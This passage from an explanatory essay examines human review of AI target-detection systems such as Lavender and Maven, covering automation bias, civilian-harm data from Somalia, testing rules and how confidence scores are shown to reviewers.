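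Accounts differ on how long people spent reviewing targets from Israel's Lavender system, which uses data about people to list suspected militants and so isn't an overhead detector. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the choice of threshold deserves at least as much scrutiny as the reviewer.

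Supporters can also point out that people make fatal mistakes on their own. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Trusting automation has also killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because the automated identification failed and crews habitually used the automatic settings.

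### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation into whether Maven had made US strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. The investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. The last row is calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

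| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher rate. Maven could still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. Whether it did is a separate question from whether it made each strike more or less accurate.

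The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about accuracy. The rates are one in 7 of 64 strikes (about 9) and one in 5 of 153 (about 31). They differ by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +17, so chance alone could explain the difference.

Policy changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Some of the looser rules were already in force at the end of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the old policy from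 the new one.

The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although the command's internal documents listed seven reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The command said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) that the militant group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and forced some residents to make false claims. False claims would distort the before-and-after comparison only if they became more or less common over the four years.

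A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon classifies the information needed for that comparison, and The Intercept accepts that firm conclusions are nearly impossible without it. The investigation therefore undercuts any claim that Maven visibly protected civilians, but doesn't show that Maven harmed them. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published reply included no figures.

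### Rules on testing and human review

The strictest US military requirement, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. It requires tests to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems work as expected in realistic operating conditions, and more tests after significant changes. Under a rule like this, moving a detector from desert to snow should require new tests. But the directive may not cover a separate program that only suggests targets to people, because such a program is not obviously a weapon system.

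International texts have a similar gap. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the nonbinding, US-led Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. It calls for rigorous testing within a system's defined uses and, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, for training that helps personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons also asks states to detect and reduce automation bias. But according to Bot Mutiny, the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would leave out Maven.

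The laws of war apply whatever software an army uses. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States hasn't ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The protocol doesn't specify what probability counts as doubt, so commanders still have to choose a threshold.

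The main US association of state insurance regulators issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have adopted it. Under it, insurers should test and retest their systems, for example by comparing results after deployment with those from development, or with expert reviews. An insurer could do this by having inspectors visit a random sample of roofs in each region. The bulletin sets no maximum error rate, and a good national average could hide bad results in one state.

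Requiring a person to approve each decision does not replace this kind of testing, because a reviewer who approves everything still meets the requirement.

### Showing, simplifying or hiding the score

The best argument for showing scores is that users differ in which errors they most need to avoid. A rescue team may want every detection above 0.05, while a tax office may want only those above 0.9. Without scores, both have to accept the developer's threshold.

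Low scores can also make people more careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low scores made users trust and agree with the AI less and take longer over their decisions, while high scores raised trust only slightly. But in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, the classifiers often kept giving high scores under cloud and noise while their accuracy collapsed, so users would have seen few low scores to warn them.

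Coarse categories such as "likely" and "possible" avoid the false precision of a score like 0.93, and they are easier to check. An agency can check a hundred detections from each category in a new region and print the result beside the box, for example "61 of 100 checked detections in this category were right". That is more useful than either the word or the raw score. But categories lose detail, so one that runs from 0.8 to 1 doesn't help someone whose threshold is 0.9. If developers define the categories by raw scores and nobody checks them, an overconfident detector will put many wrong detections in "likely". The cadets' response to "extensively tested" suggests that a few reassuring words can influence people as much as a number.

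Hiding the score should make a reviewer's judgement more independent of the detector's, because seeing 0.97 gives them a reason to look less carefully. But the detector's box still influences people, as it did in Matzen and colleagues' experiments, where participants saw no scores. Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the detector's, a common suggestion, offers limited protection. Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Hiding scores also means that reviewers lose the warning a low score gives and find it harder to decide what to check first.

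How people use the scores should depend mainly on whether anyone has checked them in the current conditions. Until then, nobody knows how often a detection scored 0.97 in a new region is correct, so it seems better to use the scores only to decide what to work on first. After a check, grouping the scores into categories and reporting each category's local precision is probably the best default. Full scores make sense for users with enough local labels to recalibrate them.

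Organisations can also test their reviewers, as airports do when they insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If an agency adds 200 known false detections to the queue and reviewers reject 160 of them, the rejection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. In the opening example, where a quarter of the detections were right and the threshold was 0.9, the reviewers would have needed to reject about 193 of the 200.
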